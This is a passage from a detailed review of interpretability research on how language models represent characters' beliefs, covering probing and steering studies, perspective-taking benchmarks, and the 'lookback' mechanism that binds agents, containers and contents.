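The next table gives accuracy before and after steering with the most effective direction. For the last two tasks, Zhu and colleagues reused the direction from the first task. "Both" means the model correctly answered the true-belief and false-belief versions of the same story.

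| Task | Model | True belief | False belief | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infer the belief from what the character saw | Mistral | 95% → 85% | 33% → 66% | 31% → 58% |
| | DeepSeek | 73% → 63% | 47% → 74% | 37% → 38% |
| Predict the character's action | Mistral | 92% → 90% | 30% → 40% | 26% → 33% |
| | DeepSeek | 77% → 75% | 48% → 57% | 31% → 37% |
| Infer the belief from the character's action | Mistral | 91% → 73% | 22% → 38% | 16% → 22% |
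| | DeepSeek | 64% → 57% | 50% → 57% | 29% → 28% |

Mistral improved on the first task. DeepSeek gained 27 points on false beliefs but only one point on "both", so steering mostly changed which version of a story it got wrong. On the last task, Mistral lost slightly more on true beliefs than it gained on false ones. Part of that loss came from replies that did not follow the required format. Steering towards answers that contradict the facts would have much the same effect as steering towards the character's perspective, because in a false-belief story the character's belief contradicts the facts.

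The transfer between tasks still suggests that the direction registers more than the words "does not see", because it helped on the last task, where the story leaves out what the character saw. The same direction also raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy on ToMi, a set of stories with a different template, from 63.8% to 71.0%. Scores hardly changed on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or on CoLA, MRPC and QNLI, which test grammar, paraphrase and whether a passage answers a question, so the direction did not improve performance in general.

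### Larger models and different wordings

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) repeated the probing with BigToM stories on 12 models. They probed the residual stream at the last token instead of single attention heads. Six of the models were from the Llama 2 family, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each size in a base version and a "chat" version further trained to follow instructions. The other six were Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, one of them also trained to follow instructions.

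The reader's label could be decoded from the first layers onward, and accuracy reached 95% even in the 70-million-parameter Pythia. A model that small can barely write a coherent paragraph, so it is more likely that a simple cue in the statement reveals the label. The protagonist's label could be decoded only from the intermediate layers onward, as expected if the network must first combine several pieces of the story.

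How accurately probes could read the protagonist's belief also depended on the model's size and training. Probes reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B. Bortoletto and colleagues attributed this to Llama 2's training text, which was nearly seven times as long. When each model was probed at its best layer, instruction tuning added 20 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama, 11 for the 13-billion one and 5 for the largest. Probes were more accurate on the tuned 7-billion model than on the untuned 13-billion one. Tuning may have improved how the model computes beliefs, or it may only have made the result available at the last token, where a chat model begins its reply.

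In the earliest layers, probes for the protagonist's beliefs did worse than chance. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to the probes overfitting to chance patterns in the training stories. They found the same problem when they reproduced the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose code replaces every accuracy below 50% with 50%. This replacement doesn't affect the accuracies of the best heads, but it makes those of the other heads look more uniform than they were.

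As a check, they retrained the probes on shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probes capture structured belief representations and not spurious correlations. The check does rule out that a probe with thousands of weights memorised the answers, but it doesn't rule out spurious correlations. Shuffling breaks every link between the statements and their labels, so a probe that relied on the word "not" and the tone of the statement would fail too.

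They also changed the prompts in four ways:

- ten random tokens before the statement
- an extra statement taken from an unrelated story
- a note that the statement refers to the end of the story
- a sentence giving the protagonist's initial belief

Only the sentence about the initial belief made the protagonist's label easier to read from the activations. The other changes generally lowered accuracy for that label, even the note about timing, which should have removed an ambiguity. Accuracy for the reader's label stayed at around 95% or higher throughout.

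Bortoletto and colleagues measure this difference but explain little of it. One possible reason is how the labels are determined. The reader's label depends on one fact, which a probe may be able to take from the statement alone. The protagonist's label depends on two facts and how they combine, and an error about either one reverses the answer. Unrelated words can disturb the link between the statement and the event it concerns without affecting the statement itself. The one helpful change fits this account because it stated the belief directly, leaving the network less to infer.

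Finally, they steered the models with a simpler method. For each story p, they compared activations for a desired completion c⁺ and an undesired one c⁻, and averaged the differences:

v = average of [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]

Adding v to the residual stream worked much better than steering single heads. Llama-2-13B-chat answered both versions of a story correctly 91% of the time instead of 47%, and when it had to infer beliefs from actions, the figure rose from 31% to 87%. However, v also improved answers about stories in which an irrelevant event changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the coffee. Bortoletto and colleagues take this as a sign that steering does no harm elsewhere. It may equally mean that v pushes the model towards the right option in general, since the two completions also differ in whether they are right.

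### Agents behind closed doors

A written story can state what a character did not see. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses short videos in which walls and doors limit what agents can see. Its dataset, GridToM, contains 1,296 pairs of videos and descriptions. Two agents move through three rooms on a grid, and an agent behind a closed door cannot perceive anything beyond it. The descriptions spell out each agent's perspective.

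Given both video and text, GPT-4o answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones, where the door stays open. People scored 99.9% on both. GPT-4o answered as if almost every character were ignorant, and o3-mini did the same on reworded Sally stories.

Li and colleagues trained probes on the attention heads of two smaller models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, each with about seven billion parameters. Probes on many heads, from the middle layers to the last, could tell correct examples from incorrect ones. But an example counted as correct only if both the viewpoint and the belief were right. A successful probe may therefore have detected a mismatch between the video and the text, and its accuracy does not establish whether the head encodes the viewpoint, the belief or both.

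Steering raised LLaVA-Next-Video's score for getting both versions right from 0.8% to 22.0%, which is below the 25% that two independent coin tosses would give. For Qwen2-VL, Li and colleagues report 60.4% on true beliefs, 97.4% on false beliefs and 31.2% on both. These figures cannot all describe the same run, because the first two would mean the model got at least 57.8% of the pairs right. The gains on the three measures probably come from different settings, and only the score on both is very useful for judging whether the model can tell the two situations apart.

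### What others can see, and how it looks to them

Psychologists distinguish two levels of visual perspective-taking: judging whether someone can see an object (level 1) and judging how it looks from where they are (level 2). According to *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), adults make level-1 judgements quickly by following a line of sight, but level 2 takes effort because they have to suppress their own view and mentally rotate the scene. If someone facing you asks for the jar on the left, you need level 1 to exclude jars that only you can see and level 2 to work out whose left they mean.

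In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested level 2 with a card that reads, for example, "81", and a toy monkey on the other side of it. The models had to choose what the monkey sees from four options, and the correct answer was the string rotated by 180 degrees, "18". Across 103 models with at most about 90 billion parameters, average accuracy was 9%, and 76% of answers gave the string as it appears from the camera. In a separate experiment, 24 of the models recognised 90.4% of the time that the monkey's view differs from the camera's. But most of them could not rotate a string even with no monkey involved, and they got only 26.1% right on that task, barely more than chance.

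A few models could do some of the rotation but did worse when asked for the monkey's view. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right about half the time on plain rotation and a third of the time on the monkey's view. However, a wrong answer does not clearly show a mistake about what the monkey sees, because Wang and colleagues describe the card as standing upright with the monkey facing its back. Someone in that position would see the back of the card, whereas the rotated string is what they would see from across a table if the card lay flat.

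For current models, the best evidence comes from Yin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialToM*, who asked 1,172 questions about two agents in a simulated home. The model sees through one agent's eyes and answers questions about the other. These are the scores without any added memory:

| Question about the other agent | Gemini4-Argon | GPT6-Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
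| Which object can it see? | 82.2% | 75.3% | 53.4% | 58.9% |
| Which picture shows its view? | 65.0% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 36.0% |
| What has it seen, and in what order? | 41.6% | 60.9% | 35.5% | 26.4% |
| What does it believe after an object has moved? | 42.9% | 22.9% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

All four models were better at judging what the other agent can see than how things look to it. Three of them did worst on questions about how its beliefs change, while Gemini4-Argon did about as well on those as on questions about what the agent had seen. To find out where the errors arise, Yin and colleagues replaced the videos with written records of where everything was and how both agents had moved. On a sample of 280 questions, GPT6-Astra's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 87.1%. With the written records, it correctly answered 95% of the questions about visible objects and 90% of those about the other agent's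 view. Most of its errors on these two kinds of question therefore came from misreading the scene rather than from failing to work out a viewpoint.

Accuracy on belief-change questions improved only from 25% to 45%. In some of these questions, the other agent sees an object arrive somewhere but cannot know which of several similar objects it is. In 14 cases the right answer was that the agent would be unsure, and GPT6-Astra gave that answer five times. On another task, it answered "unsure" to all 20 questions, although ten had a definite answer. Complete information about who stood where was not enough for the model to reliably work out what an agent should conclude.

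### Information that is present but unused

A model can also work out what somebody sees and then not act on it. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) showed models a table with numbered blocks and a "director" on the far side. A partition hid the largest block from the director, who then asked the model to move "the largest block". Five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. When the researchers first asked which blocks the director could see, all six mostly answered correctly, but then chose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often than they had without the question.

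The models still had the information, since they had just written it down. Guo and colleagues argue that the extra question led the models to interpret "largest" in the request as largest in their own view. When the prompt explained that the director's words referred only to blocks the director could see, fewer than 1% of replies gave a correct report but chose the hidden block. A model that correctly reports someone's perspective may therefore not use it when choosing, even if it is able to.

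A probe may likewise detect information that the network doesn't use. Steering only partly rules this out, and erasing the information would be a better test. If Mistral answered questions about Noor just as well after researchers had erased everything a probe could detect about her belief, the probe had found a by-product that Mistral doesn't need to answer them.

Zhu and colleagues and Bortoletto and colleagues both recorded activations after the statement had appeared. Their probes decoded a verdict on a statement the researchers supplied, and the network may have computed that verdict only after reading it. To find a belief state that exists beforehand, a probe would have to decode "oat milk" from activations at the story's own tokens, which come before the statement. It would also have to keep working when the usual cues change, for example when Noor misses the swap but a customer tells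 her about it.

These probing results come from models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Most have 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest has 70 billion. The protagonist's belief became easier to read as models got larger, so probes might do considerably better on GPT6-Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Outside researchers cannot test this because the companies do not release the parameters. On open models, researchers can also swap activations between stories that differ in a single detail. Prakash and colleagues did this to find out how a model gets from a character's name to what that character believes.

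## How a transformer links a belief to the agent who holds it

To answer a question about what Bob believes, a model has to link the name "Bob" to a particular item in the story. Prakash and colleagues (ICLR 2026) traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this. The model labels people and things by their order of appearance, stores these labels together at certain words of the story, and then matches them against the question.

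### The stories and the models

The researchers wrote a set of short stories called CausalToM. In one of them, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The researchers ask the model what Bob or Carla believes is in one of the containers. In the simpler version, neither character sees what the other does, so Bob believes the bottle contains beer and has no belief about what is in the cup. In the other version, two more sentences state who can observe whom.

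The prompt also states that a character forms a belief only by performing or observing an action, and that the model should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. The model therefore doesn't have to work out that people believe what they see.

The researchers needed new stories because they wanted to change one element at a time. BigToM, which supplied the story about Noor and the oat milk, rarely allows this. In one BigToM story, opening a gate releases floodwater, and if the gate stays shut, the rest of the text no longer makes sense. CausalToM has 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents, and each can be swapped for another of the same kind.

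Only three of the 15 models the researchers tried answered more than 80% of the questions correctly in both versions. They are the first three in this table, which also includes two smaller models for comparison.

| Model | Nobody sees the other | The text states who sees whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
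| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |

The second version was harder for every model except the largest. Most models were better at recalling what a character did than at adding what the character saw.

The main experiments were on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model answered correctly, so the results explain only its correct answers.

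### Ordering IDs, pointers and addresses

An ordering ID is a label that records whether something is the first or second of its kind in the text, regardless of the word used. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first container, and beer is the first drink. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) had already found such labels in simpler texts, such as lists of boxes and their contents. The labels occupy a few directions in the model's activations, and shifting the activations along them changes which content the model assigns to which box.

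Prakash and colleagues found that the network uses these labels in an operation they call a lookback. The network copies one piece of information to two tokens. The first copy, called the address, is stored alongside other information that the network may need later, called the payload. The second copy, called the pointer, goes to the later token where the network will need the payload. The network then retrieves the payload by matching the pointer to the address.

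Attention heads use the pointer as the query and the address as the key, and when the two match, they copy the payload to the later token. The pointer and address need not be identical, as long as they match after the head's weights have transformed them. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn to do this because they process a story before any question about it appears. Storing information with an address is more efficient than preparing an answer to every possible question.

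To test this account, the researchers first wrote it down as an algorithm. They worked out how the algorithm's answer should change if one of its variables took a different value, and then replaced the corresponding activations in the network to see whether its answer changed in the same way. They also repeated the main tests on small parts of the activations:

h_new = W h_c + (I − W) h_o

Here h_o is a residual-stream vector from the original run and h_c is the one from the other run. The matrix W picks out a few directions and I is the identity matrix, so the resulting vector has h_c's values along those directions and h_o's values everywhere else. If this works as well as replacing the whole vector, those few directions hold the relevant information.

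### From a name to a drink

Suppose the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the network has to output the drink's name at the colon.

1. In layers 20 to 34, the words for the characters and containers in the story carry their ordering IDs. "Bob" and "bottle" are marked as first, and "Carla" and "cup" as second.

2. The network copies these IDs to the drinks. In layers 33 to 38, "beer" holds an address made of two IDs (first character, first container) and a payload, its own ID as the first drink. "Coffee" holds the same items with "second" in place of "first".

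3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle. Copies of their IDs travel through these words to the final colon, which they reach by layer 34, and serve as a pointer there. The pointer matches the address at "beer", so the network copies the payload, "first drink", to the colon. This is the binding lookback.

4. "First drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It stays at the colon from layer 34 to layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56 it matches the copy of the same ID at "beer", and the network retrieves the word. This is the answer lookback.

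If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer combines the first character with the second container, and neither drink has that address. The correct answer is then "unknown", but the published algorithm has no step for this case, so it doesn't explain how the network produces that answer.

### A swapped pointer

In step 4, the network holds "first drink" for many layers before it holds "beer". The best evidence for this comes from an experiment with two stories like these:

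| | First event | Second event | What does Carla believe the cup contains? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Bob fills the bottle with beer | Carla fills the cup with coffee | Coffee |
| Counterfactual | Carla fills the cup with tea | Bob fills the bottle with some other drink | Tea |

The researchers copied the residual stream at the final colon from the counterfactual run into the original run, one layer at a time. When they replaced it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs. By then the network has already retrieved the drink, so the replacement brings the word into the original run.

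When the vector was replaced between layers 34 and 52, the model output "beer", which is the wrong answer to both questions and does not occur in the counterfactual story. If the replacement vector had contained the answer, the output would have been "tea". If it had contained an instruction to find Carla's drink, the model would have retrieved "coffee" from the original story. "Beer" makes sense only if the vector contained something like "the first drink", which is tea in the counterfactual story and beer in the original. A replacement that only disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce "beer" so consistently.

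Two more experiments located the addresses. In one, the counterfactual was the original story with its two events reversed, which kept the words the same but changed every ordering ID. The researchers copied the activations at "beer" and "coffee" from this version to the same words in the original. In layers 33 to 38, this made the model give the wrong character's drink. The question about Carla still pointed to "second", but the label "second" was now at "beer".

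In the other experiment, the researchers exchanged the labels at their source, the words for the characters and containers. This alone had little effect on the answer, because the pointer and the address both come from these words and still match if both change. When the researchers also held the drinks' activations fixed, so that only the pointer could change, the answer switched to the other drink. This is strong evidence that the network makes two copies of the same label, as a lookback requires.

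The team repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found the same mechanism. For these models, the team replaced only whole vectors, to save computation.

### When one character can see the other

The second version of the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe his. Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee, while Carla still has no belief about the bottle. The bindings from step 2 don't give the answer for Bob, because "coffee" has Carla's address.

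Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for cases where one character can see another. At the sentence that says who can see whom, the network forms a "visibility ID" that represents the relation between observer and observed. One copy stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the words of the question as a pointer. When the two match, the network retrieves information about Carla and uses it to answer the question about Bob.

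The evidence comes from pairs of stories in which a character cannot see the other in the original but can in the counterfactual. A successful replacement changes the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Whether it succeeds depends on where and at which layer the researchers make it:

| Replaced activations | Layers at which the answer changes |
| --- | --- |
| The sentences about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
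| The question and everything after it | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onward |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither replacement works alone, as the cloakroom picture predicts. By layer 24 the network has made both halves of the ticket, so replacing only one leaves two halves that don't match. After layer 31 the network has already retrieved the payload, so replacing the activations at the question is enough.

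The payload's contents are less clear. The researchers think it is Carla's ordering ID, which would let the network look up the coffee at Carla's address. To check, they stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier text. This made their intervention less successful, which suggests that the sentence collects necessary information from there. They present the ordering ID explanation as speculation because, with two characters, they could not determine what that information is.

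The two-character design also allows a simpler explanation. If Bob can see Carla, he knows everything that happens in the story, so the right answer about his belief is always the container's true content. A signal that switched the model's answer from "unknown" to the true content would therefore work as well as one that added Carla's actions to Bob's beliefs. A story with a third character whom Bob cannot see would separate the two explanations. The researchers also tested stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. All three models handled these stories when no character could see another, and the binding and answer lookbacks worked as before in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. When the text stated who could see whom, none of the models was reliably right, so the researchers did not look for a mechanism. The evidence for the visibility lookback is therefore limited to stories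 in which a character who can see the other knows everything that happens.

### Does each agent have a belief state?

Prakash and colleagues describe the visibility lookback as bringing one character's knowledge into another's "belief state". Their experiments suggest that the network stores links and computes a belief from them when a question requires it, rather than keeping a running record for each character, as the term could imply.

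The order of the text supports this, because the story mentions the coffee before it says whether Bob can see Carla. Nothing stored at the word "coffee" can therefore depend on whether Bob saw her pour it. What is stored there links the coffee to Carla and the cup, and the network has to add Bob later. It could do so at the visibility sentence, by storing a complete entry such as "Bob: cup, coffee" that it could use to answer any later question. None of the experiments tested for such an entry, so they don't rule it out. They also don't show what the network would do if the text said at the beginning that Bob was watching.

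It is also unclear whether the stored links represent beliefs. When the characters can't see each other, "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" has the same answer as "What did Bob put in the bottle?", so a network that recorded only actions would answer correctly. CausalToM never requires the network to represent a false belief, because each container gets one drink and keeps it. A character either knows what is in the container or has no belief about it.

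Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, which does include false beliefs, and found similar results in similar layers. The pointer for the answer was at the final token in layers 33 to 51, compared with 34 to 52 before, and the answer itself appeared after layer 59. In one test, the right answer to Noor's story was "almond milk", and the right answer to an unrelated counterfactual story was "thrilling plot". Replacing the pointer in Noor's story with the one from the unrelated story made the model answer "oat milk", so the pointer still worked in a story about something else.

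It is uncertain what this pointer stands for. Oat milk is mentioned first in Noor's story, and it was also in the pitcher before the swap, so an ordering ID that means "the first one mentioned" and a signal that means "the situation before the change" would both lead to oat milk. CausalToM can separate order from other properties because its events can come in either order, but a story about a change normally describes the old situation first. Sahin and colleagues, who studied such changes in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, interpret the signal they found as pointing to the answer's role, not its exact position.

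The directions that carry the pointer also differed between the two sets of stories, though the layers and the general procedure were similar. A tool built to read or change the pointer in CausalToM would therefore probably fail on BigToM. Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM results preliminary, partly because they could not repeat every experiment with its stories.

A lookback may not be necessary for every belief. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) argues that an asserted belief goes directly to the place where the network reads its answer, and that only a derived belief has to get there by a lookback.

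### Information that becomes active when needed

Networks also seem to separate stored information from information in use when they learn a new task from examples. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models prompts with several questions and answers that followed the same rule, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then took the residual-stream vector at the last colon, just before the answer, and inserted it into a prompt that had a new word but no examples. On most tasks, this made the model apply the rule.

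In the Gemma models, vectors from other punctuation and formatting tokens almost never had this effect. Yet a simple classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt was about from nearly all of these tokens. Task information was present throughout, but it took a form that could direct the model's behaviour only just before an answer.

These experiments tested tasks, not beliefs, but they suggest that a probe could find traces of Bob's belief at many places in a story even if the version that determines the answer does not form until the question is asked. However, on two of the 14 tasks, which involved counting colours or fruits in a list, the inserted vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave, even with 32 examples. Li and colleagues suspect that such tasks require the model to track intermediate states, which one vector at one token may not capture. Following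 a belief through several events would probably require this too, so the comparison may not hold in those cases.

### More people

Two characters are an easy case for a system that relies on order, but earlier work gave some reason to expect trouble with more. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that the vectors linking entities to their attributes lie in a continuous space. Models could reliably distinguish vectors that were far apart in this space but had difficulty with close ones.

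Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested longer lists directly in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They argue that the lookback study, which Geiger co-wrote, examined position only in a narrow setting. Their experiments also make each hypothesis predict a different answer. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is about Tim. In the counterfactual, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is about Ann. Just before the model retrieves its answer, the researchers replace the activations at the end of the original text with those from the counterfactual.

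- "Jam" means that the activations contained a position, because Ann came second in the counterfactual and jam is second in the original.
- "Ale" means that they contained Ann's name, since that is what Ann loves in the original. The researchers call this the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie" means that they contained a direct pointer to the word "pie", the right answer in the counterfactual. This is the reflexive mechanism.

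When the text contained 20 groups of items, position determined the answer almost by itself for groups at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers of Gemma-2-2B, the model the researchers examined most closely. Many of the other answers were items close to the right position. The name and the direct pointer compensated for some of this imprecision. The same mixture of position, name and pointer appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

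The researchers described the mixture with a formula for the score of the item in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

The three mechanisms select a group by position (p), by name (l) and by direct pointer (r). N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on where p is in the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights w come from fitting the formula to data. The formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B had a similarity of about 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating all the items as equally likely.

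In the story about Bob and Carla, the answer "beer" showed that position outweighed Carla's name. The results for longer lists suggest that this would change in a story with many people, where names would matter more. They also suggest that if the model represents position imprecisely, it might mistakenly attribute one person's belief to someone the story mentions just before or after.

### More changes

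CausalToM also leaves out stories in which characters act more than once or change their minds. If a container's contents changed several times, two or more drinks would have that container in their addresses, and the network would need some way to find the latest drink that the character knows about.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, examined a single change, in stories without agents. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then tells the model to swap the contents of R and S, and asks what is in R. The network could rewrite its record after the swap. It could also keep the original record and redirect the question, so that a question about R retrieves what was in S. For a swap of boxes i and j, the redirection is

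ρ(i) = j, ρ(j) = i, and ρ(k) = k for every other box k.

The results favoured redirection. Replacing the activations at the full stop after the swap mainly affected the box that the question asked about, whereas it should have changed the answers about all the boxes if the network had rewritten its record. Replacing the activations at the final colon had a stronger and more consistent effect on all the boxes. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. The other three models also showed signs of redirection, although the Llama models stored the relevant labels in a different part of the attention mechanism.

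A network that redirects questions has to apply all the relevant changes in the right order when it is asked one. The models that Tang and colleagues studied are prone to errors at this step because their tag for removed objects applies to every box. The researchers wrote three kinds of text to provoke such errors, and the table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
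| --- | --- | --- |
| An instruction removes the hat from a box that doesn't contain it, and the hat is in another box | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and an instruction removes it from one of them | 56% | 27% |
| An instruction removes the peach from one box, and the next one puts it in another | 62% | 1% |

The larger model almost always got the peach example right, so it can take the order of two events into account. It still confused two pills in more than a quarter of cases.

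Neither study includes a character who could miss a change. If Bob saw the swap and Carla did not, the network would have to redirect questions about Bob's beliefs but not Carla's. The visibility lookback might provide the information for this, but researchers would have to find it in a story where some characters see changes that others miss. So far, the models have not answered questions about beliefs reliably enough even in stories with three characters and no changes.

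## Whether models have a mechanism specific to belief

A lookback isn't specific to beliefs, since a network could also match a pointer to an address to find what a box contains or what a variable in a program stands for. The network may therefore treat Sally's belief like any other version of events that can differ from the facts, such as an old photograph, or it may have a mechanism that it uses only for people's beliefs.

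A part of the network is specific to belief if it matters for questions about what someone believes, but not for matched questions about other things that can be wrong or out of date, such as photographs. Comparing beliefs only with facts cannot establish this, because the same part might also matter for questions about photographs. Three research groups published relevant experiments in 2026, but only some of those experiments compare beliefs with other things that can be wrong or out of date.

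### A shared format and separate switches

In July, Steele and colleagues gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Each text ended with either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is", and the model had to supply the colour. A model that gets both right has distinguished Anna's belief from the cup's actual colour, and the researchers wanted to know where in the network this happens.

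The researchers swapped activations between two runs along a few directions, as in the lookback experiments. They chose the directions with distributed alignment search, which leaves the network's weights unchanged and adjusts the directions until swapping along them is as effective as possible at producing the other run's answer.

At the colour word, the procedure found directions that controlled answers about Anna's belief. The researchers then tested the same directions on questions about reality, using a scale where 1 means the directions work as well as they did on the belief questions and 0 means they do no better than random directions. The scores were 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral-7B and 0.87 in OLMo-2-7B. The result also held at five depths in Qwen2.5-7B, and with materials in place of colours.

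Steele and colleagues call these directions a value slot. The network stores the two colours in the same format but each at its own word in the text, so the slot is not a single place. The shared format is not very surprising, since there is little reason for a network to represent "blue" differently when only Anna thinks something is blue.

The difference between belief and reality appeared at the last word of the question. The researchers took a second text about someone's belief with a different object and colour, for instance a bowl that Ben believes is green. They copied the model's activations along a few directions from that text into the end of the incomplete sentence "The cup is", which models normally complete with the true colour. The model would now answer "green" if those directions carried a colour, or "blue", the believed colour of the cup, if they carried something like an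 instruction to give the believed colour.

The models always answered "blue", never "green". Copying from a text about a fact had the opposite effect, changing answers about Anna's belief to "red". The researchers call the two sets of directions routers. Using the wrong router produced at most 28% of the effect, and the two sets were nearly at right angles, so they work more like two separate mechanisms than two settings of one mechanism.

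A swap can succeed along directions that the network does not normally use, so the researchers also deleted each router during ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, deleting the belief router reduced accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero, and deleting the reality router reduced accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2.2%. In both cases the model tended to give the other colour instead. Deleting the router for the other type of question, or eight random directions, changed little. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, although its accuracy started at only 60% and 77%.

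However, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could distinguish perfectly, from layer 1 to layer 28, between colour words in the clause about Anna and those in the clause about reality. Attention can produce this result by carrying information from "Anna believes" to the later word "blue". The directions that represent the colour do not depend on this information, but a router has to find the believed colour and could use the information as an address. Steele and colleagues think their router may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but they have not tested how it affects the matching of queries and keys.

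These texts have only one believer, so the router could represent "the believed colour" rather than "the colour Anna believes the cup is". The experiments do not show whether it could pick out Anna's belief if Ben had a different one about the same cup.

### Stated beliefs and inferred ones

In the cup example, the text asserts the belief. To test beliefs that must be derived from what a character sees, the researchers used texts in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them at work. Directions trained on either kind of belief also controlled the other, with scores between 0.74 and 0.97 in models without instruction tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, directions trained on derived beliefs scored 0.89 on asserted ones, but those trained on asserted beliefs scored only 0.47 on derived ones. The two sets of eight directions had about three in common.

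But derived beliefs need an extra step. When the researchers changed which painter Carol had seen, the model's answer about her belief changed in about 99% of cases. When they added a sentence about who saw what to an asserted belief, the answer stayed the same in 95% to 100% of cases. This fits the researchers' view that only derived beliefs need a lookback. Their experiments show that the answer depends on what Carol saw, but do not locate the part of the network that computes this.

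Models began to answer such questions correctly without examples between about 3 and 7 billion parameters. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed, and three with 7 billion succeeded whichever painter came last. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on the order of events, which suggests that it was often repeating the last colour.

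Part of this change reflects whether a model displays an ability it already has. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-3B reached 87% regardless of sentence order. Similar examples did not help it with the cup that Anna believes is blue but is really red. It instead picked up a strategy that depended on sentence order, so the smaller model seems to lack the ability to keep a belief apart from a conflicting fact.

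### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

Linguists disagree about whether beliefs need separate treatment. Formal semanticists, who describe meaning with logic, distinguish beliefs from hypotheticals, memories and pictures because each permits different inferences. If Lois believes that Superman can fly, it does not follow that she believes Clark Kent can, even though they are the same man. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead proposed that all these contexts involve one operation, which sets up a "mental space" where things can have different properties than in reality.

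Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested which view fits language models better. Their texts gave an object one colour in reality and another in a painting, a dream, a film, someone's belief, the past or a hypothetical situation, among others. They trained directions on one kind of context, applied them to another, and calculated

transfer = (effect on the other context − effect of random directions) / (effect on the original context − effect of random directions)

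The averages were 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B, all above the 0.7 threshold the researchers had set in advance for a shared mechanism. Directions trained on paintings transferred less well than the rest. Probes showed that related contexts, such as "yesterday" and "in the past", were more alike than unrelated ones, but belief and hypotheticals were no further apart than unrelated contexts usually were.

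The study is broad, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about belief. First, its main results come from models of about 3 billion parameters, and models of that size had trouble distinguishing Anna's belief from reality. Second, in Qwen2.5-3B the researchers made the swap in layer 34 of 36, where the vector may already contain the colour the model is about to write. Directions that encoded only a colour would also transfer between contexts. To rule this out for paintings, the researchers used a second text with a different colour, and that colour appeared in at most 13% of answers. They do not report the same check for transfer between contexts.

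Even if the switch is truly shared, it could signal only "not the real colour", because each text in the transfer tests contained just one alternative to reality. A text that gives the cup's colour in Anna's belief, in a painting and yesterday would require a more precise signal. Qwen2.5-3B answered questions about texts with one to four alternatives with 85% to 95% accuracy. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the routers for two such alternatives are separate.

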